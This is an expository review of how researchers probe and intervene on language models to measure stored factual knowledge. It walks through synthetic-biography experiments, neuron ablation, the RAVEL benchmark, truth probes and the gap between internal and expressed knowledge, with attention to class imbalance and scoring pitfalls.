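### Biographies with known answers

Researchers can be more certain about what a model has stored when they control its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the names at random and every attribute except the work city independently, with all values equally likely, so a probe could not benefit from guessing a common answer or from clues in a name.

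A random guess is right 0.5% of the time for birth city, which has 200 options, and 0.3% of the time for university, which has 300. Work city depends on the employer, and 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, so always guessing New York would be right about 13.7% of the time. A probe that scored 13.7% would therefore be no better than guessing for work city, but about 40 times better than chance for university.

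After this training, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The results depended heavily on how varied the biographies were:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
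| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies, different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, different wording and random orders | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the text and predicted the attributes with over 99% accuracy when they continued a biography from the training data. But they could not retrieve the same facts to answer a question, even after fine-tuning on similar questions about 50,000 other people.

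Two kinds of probe suggest why. In the first, position-based probing, Allen-Zhu and Li ran a whole biography through the model and tried to predict all six attributes from the activations just before each one. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at earlier positions and 99.5% of the time just before the employer's name. When it had been trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

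In query-based probing, the input was only the person's full name. The probe's accuracy closely followed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions, so if a probe could read an attribute from the name, the model could usually state it. The models trained on one biography per person had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding text rather than to the person. They did best on questions about the birth date, which always came straight after the name, but answered only 33% of those correctly.

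These probes also made small adjustments to the model's token vectors. For query-based probing of the smallest model, this added about 816,000 trainable parameters, which would normally raise the concern that the probe had learned the answers from its labels. Here, the random draw of attributes serves the same purpose as a control task, because each person's attributes are independent of everyone else's, so labels for some people cannot help the probe predict the attributes of others.

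The experiment shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights, and that access to a fact can depend on text about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned on questions about the celebrities, accuracy for people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained on little besides biographies, so the percentages will not carry over to large models trained on web text.

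Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, found a similar link in models trained on ordinary text. They trained a probe on the activations for an entity's name to predict what share of questions about that entity the model would answer correctly. On new entities, the probe's predictions correlated with the true share at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views, so the probe picked up more than an entity's fame. It may still have picked up which entities are easy to guess about, since a model can answer some questions correctly by giving a common answer.

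### Removing a neuron

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher can remove or change it and see whether the model's answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this by disabling the neurons that best predicted a person's sex, occupation or living status, one at a time. They gave the model a few solved examples and asked it to classify people. Disabling a neuron had very little effect on the answers.

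They offer two explanations. An earlier part of the model may already have computed the fact, so the neuron only responds to it and later layers can get it elsewhere. Or the model may store the fact redundantly, so other neurons make up for the missing one.

Redundancy can hide a neuron's role. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the log-odds that the model will answer "politician". If nothing else contributes, the total is 5, which gives a probability of 0.993. Disabling one neuron lowers the total to 4.5 and the probability to 0.989, so the answer stays the same. Counting correct answers would therefore miss the neuron's effect, but measuring log-odds would reveal a 10% drop. Disabling all ten at once would help to show whether the model uses these neurons, because the answer should change only if it depends on them.

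Single neurons also matter less in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled a neuron that responded to French text, the model's prediction error on French rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. If disabling one neuron in a large model has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the fact.

Label proportions affect this kind of test too. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of people in each of six equally common occupations, and disabling a neuron makes it misclassify every politician. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. If politicians were only 2% of the people, it would fall to 88%, and the tester might dismiss the change as noise. Reporting accuracy separately for each occupation avoids the problem.

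### Swapping one attribute for another

Setting a neuron to zero may put the model in a state that no real input would produce. An interchange intervention avoids this by replacing the neuron's value with the one it has on another input. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases a benchmark on these interventions, with 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates and three other types of entity.

To test whether part of an activation carries a city's continent, the tester runs "Tokyo is a large city" through the model and records that part. The tester then runs "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the same part with Tokyo's. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the model uses that part to name the continent. The swap should not change other attributes, so the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

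The benchmark combines two scores. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value. Iso is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is:

Disentangle = ½ · (Cause + Iso)

Averaging Cause and Iso works much like balanced accuracy. If the two cities differ in every attribute, a method that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. Replacing everything the model has computed about Paris would ideally give a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, which also averages 0.5.

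Without this averaging, the test would have the same imbalance as a one-versus-rest task. The benchmark has six attributes for cities, so if a tester asked about each one equally often, an intervention that changed nothing would be right 83% of the time. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) avoids this with a test set in which half of the pairs are about the attribute being changed.

Common values can still inflate the Cause score if the tester pairs cities at random. If four continents have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the cities, two random cities are on the same continent 30% of the time. An intervention that changes nothing would then appear to succeed on 30% of the continent questions, so a tester should count only pairs with different values.

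The mix of questions matters in training too. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the benchmark to look for the language attribute of cities in Llama-3.1-8B and samples training pairs about language at a 5:1 ratio to pairs about the other five attributes. With few language questions, a method could do well in training by changing almost nothing, just as a probe can do well by learning the class prior.

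Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which part of the activation to swap. One method swaps only the directions that a linear probe reads, which directly tests whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. On Llama 2 7B, the most effective method was their own, multi-task distributed alignment search. It learns which directions to swap by training both to change the target answer and to preserve the others. The directions that best allow a probe to predict an attribute are therefore not necessarily the best ones for changing the model's answer.

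Distributed alignment search is trained on the model's answers, so it may find directions that push the model towards an answer whether or not the model normally uses them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found signs of this in CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 tasks. Swapping only the learned directions typically shifted the answer two to three times as much as swapping the whole activation. If the swap only carried over information from the other input, one would expect swapping part of the activation to have no more effect than swapping all of it. An error in the benchmark's code affected 19 of the tasks, but the learned directions also had the larger effect in all 90 comparisons on the other ten.

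The same excess would be harder to notice in RAVEL, which counts correct answers, so its score cannot exceed 100%. CausalGym reports a useful check called selectivity, the difference in results between the real task and a control task.

RAVEL has two further limits. It generally keeps only questions the model already answers correctly, so it tests how a model uses facts it can state and does not measure how many facts it has. Some attributes may also be impossible to separate. If a model works out a city's continent from its country, changing the country can also change the continent. A low Iso score may then reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the method.

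### True and false completions

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, using CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true and false completions. They hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, but probes that used only a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% at the best layer.

They think the probe picked up a pattern of confusion caused by an unexpected completion, and did not conclude that the model has a truth feature. "The capital of France is Rome" is false, but it is also surprising, and a language model is trained to predict what usually comes next. Using equal numbers of true and false statements would not separate the two explanations. If only 5% of the statements were surprising truths or natural-sounding falsehoods, a probe that detected only surprise could be 95% accurate. A better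 test would use many statements such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is false but unsurprising.

A model can also recognise a false answer without being able to identify the true one. For example, it may rate "Rome" as implausible for the capital of France but be unable to choose between Paris and Lyon.

### Internal and expressed knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a test that requires this choice. They asked each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They left out relations such as occupation and musical genre because a model can often guess these by giving a common answer.

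For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were right. They then measured knowledge of each fact as:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The score can come from the model's outputs or from its activations. The output-based scores included the probability of generating the answer and the probability that the model calls it correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave these results:

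| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

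B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, which probably explains why the model favoured BMW. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have rejected all six answers and scored no better than always answering "wrong".

Scoring answers in pairs avoids most of the class-imbalance problem. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so labeling every answer "wrong" would be 98% accurate. K compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time, so random scores average 0.5 however many wrong answers there are. Giving every answer the same score yields a K of 0, because a tie doesn't count as ranking the right answer higher.

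ROC AUC also compares pairs of answers, but testers usually pool the answers to all questions. Suppose 80 of 100 answers to an easy question are right, and 10 of 100 answers to a hard one. A probe that gives every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1 has a pooled ROC AUC of 0.85. Its K is 0 for both questions, because it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

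K still depends on which wrong answers the test includes. Random people would be easy to rule out as someone's spouse, which is why Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers from the model itself. A probe could also raise its K by favouring answers that are often correct, such as large manufacturers.

The probe beat the best output-based score for all four relations in all three models. The probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The practical gain was smaller, as choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

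Some of the gap may come from the probe's training. It learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores had no training. Its positive examples were answers that matched the database exactly, and its negative examples were wrong answers sampled with extra randomness, so the probe may have learned what a typical database answer looks like. The Volvo question also contains a surface cue, since both right answers include a word from the product's name.

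### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced cut-off?

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's outputs. In a test with exact labels, the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones with a score of 0.887 to 0.980. A trained probe raised that score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

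The models' answers were much worse than these rankings because their cut-offs were in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% for the small model and from 85% to 94% for the larger one. A probe's bias needs the same correction when the share of positives changes.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the answers. Another result in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* challenges the gap more seriously. When models generated their own answers, a baseline using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat the probes on new data. Running that baseline on the spouse, manufacturer, record label and author questions would show how much of the 40% gap surface features account for.

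Cut-offs can also make methods disagree about whether a model knows something. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. One method prompts the model for its confidence, and another adds "none of the above" to the options and checks whether the model chooses it. For Mistral-7B on a test of everyday reasoning, these two methods gave the same result on only 7% of the questions.

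Agreement can be this low even when the methods rank the questions in the same order. If one method accepts 95% of the questions and the other accepts 5%, they can agree on at most 10%. The researchers attribute the low agreement to large differences in how often each method labels a question as unknown to the model. A single method's verdicts also changed when they shuffled the answer options, which does not affect what a model has stored.
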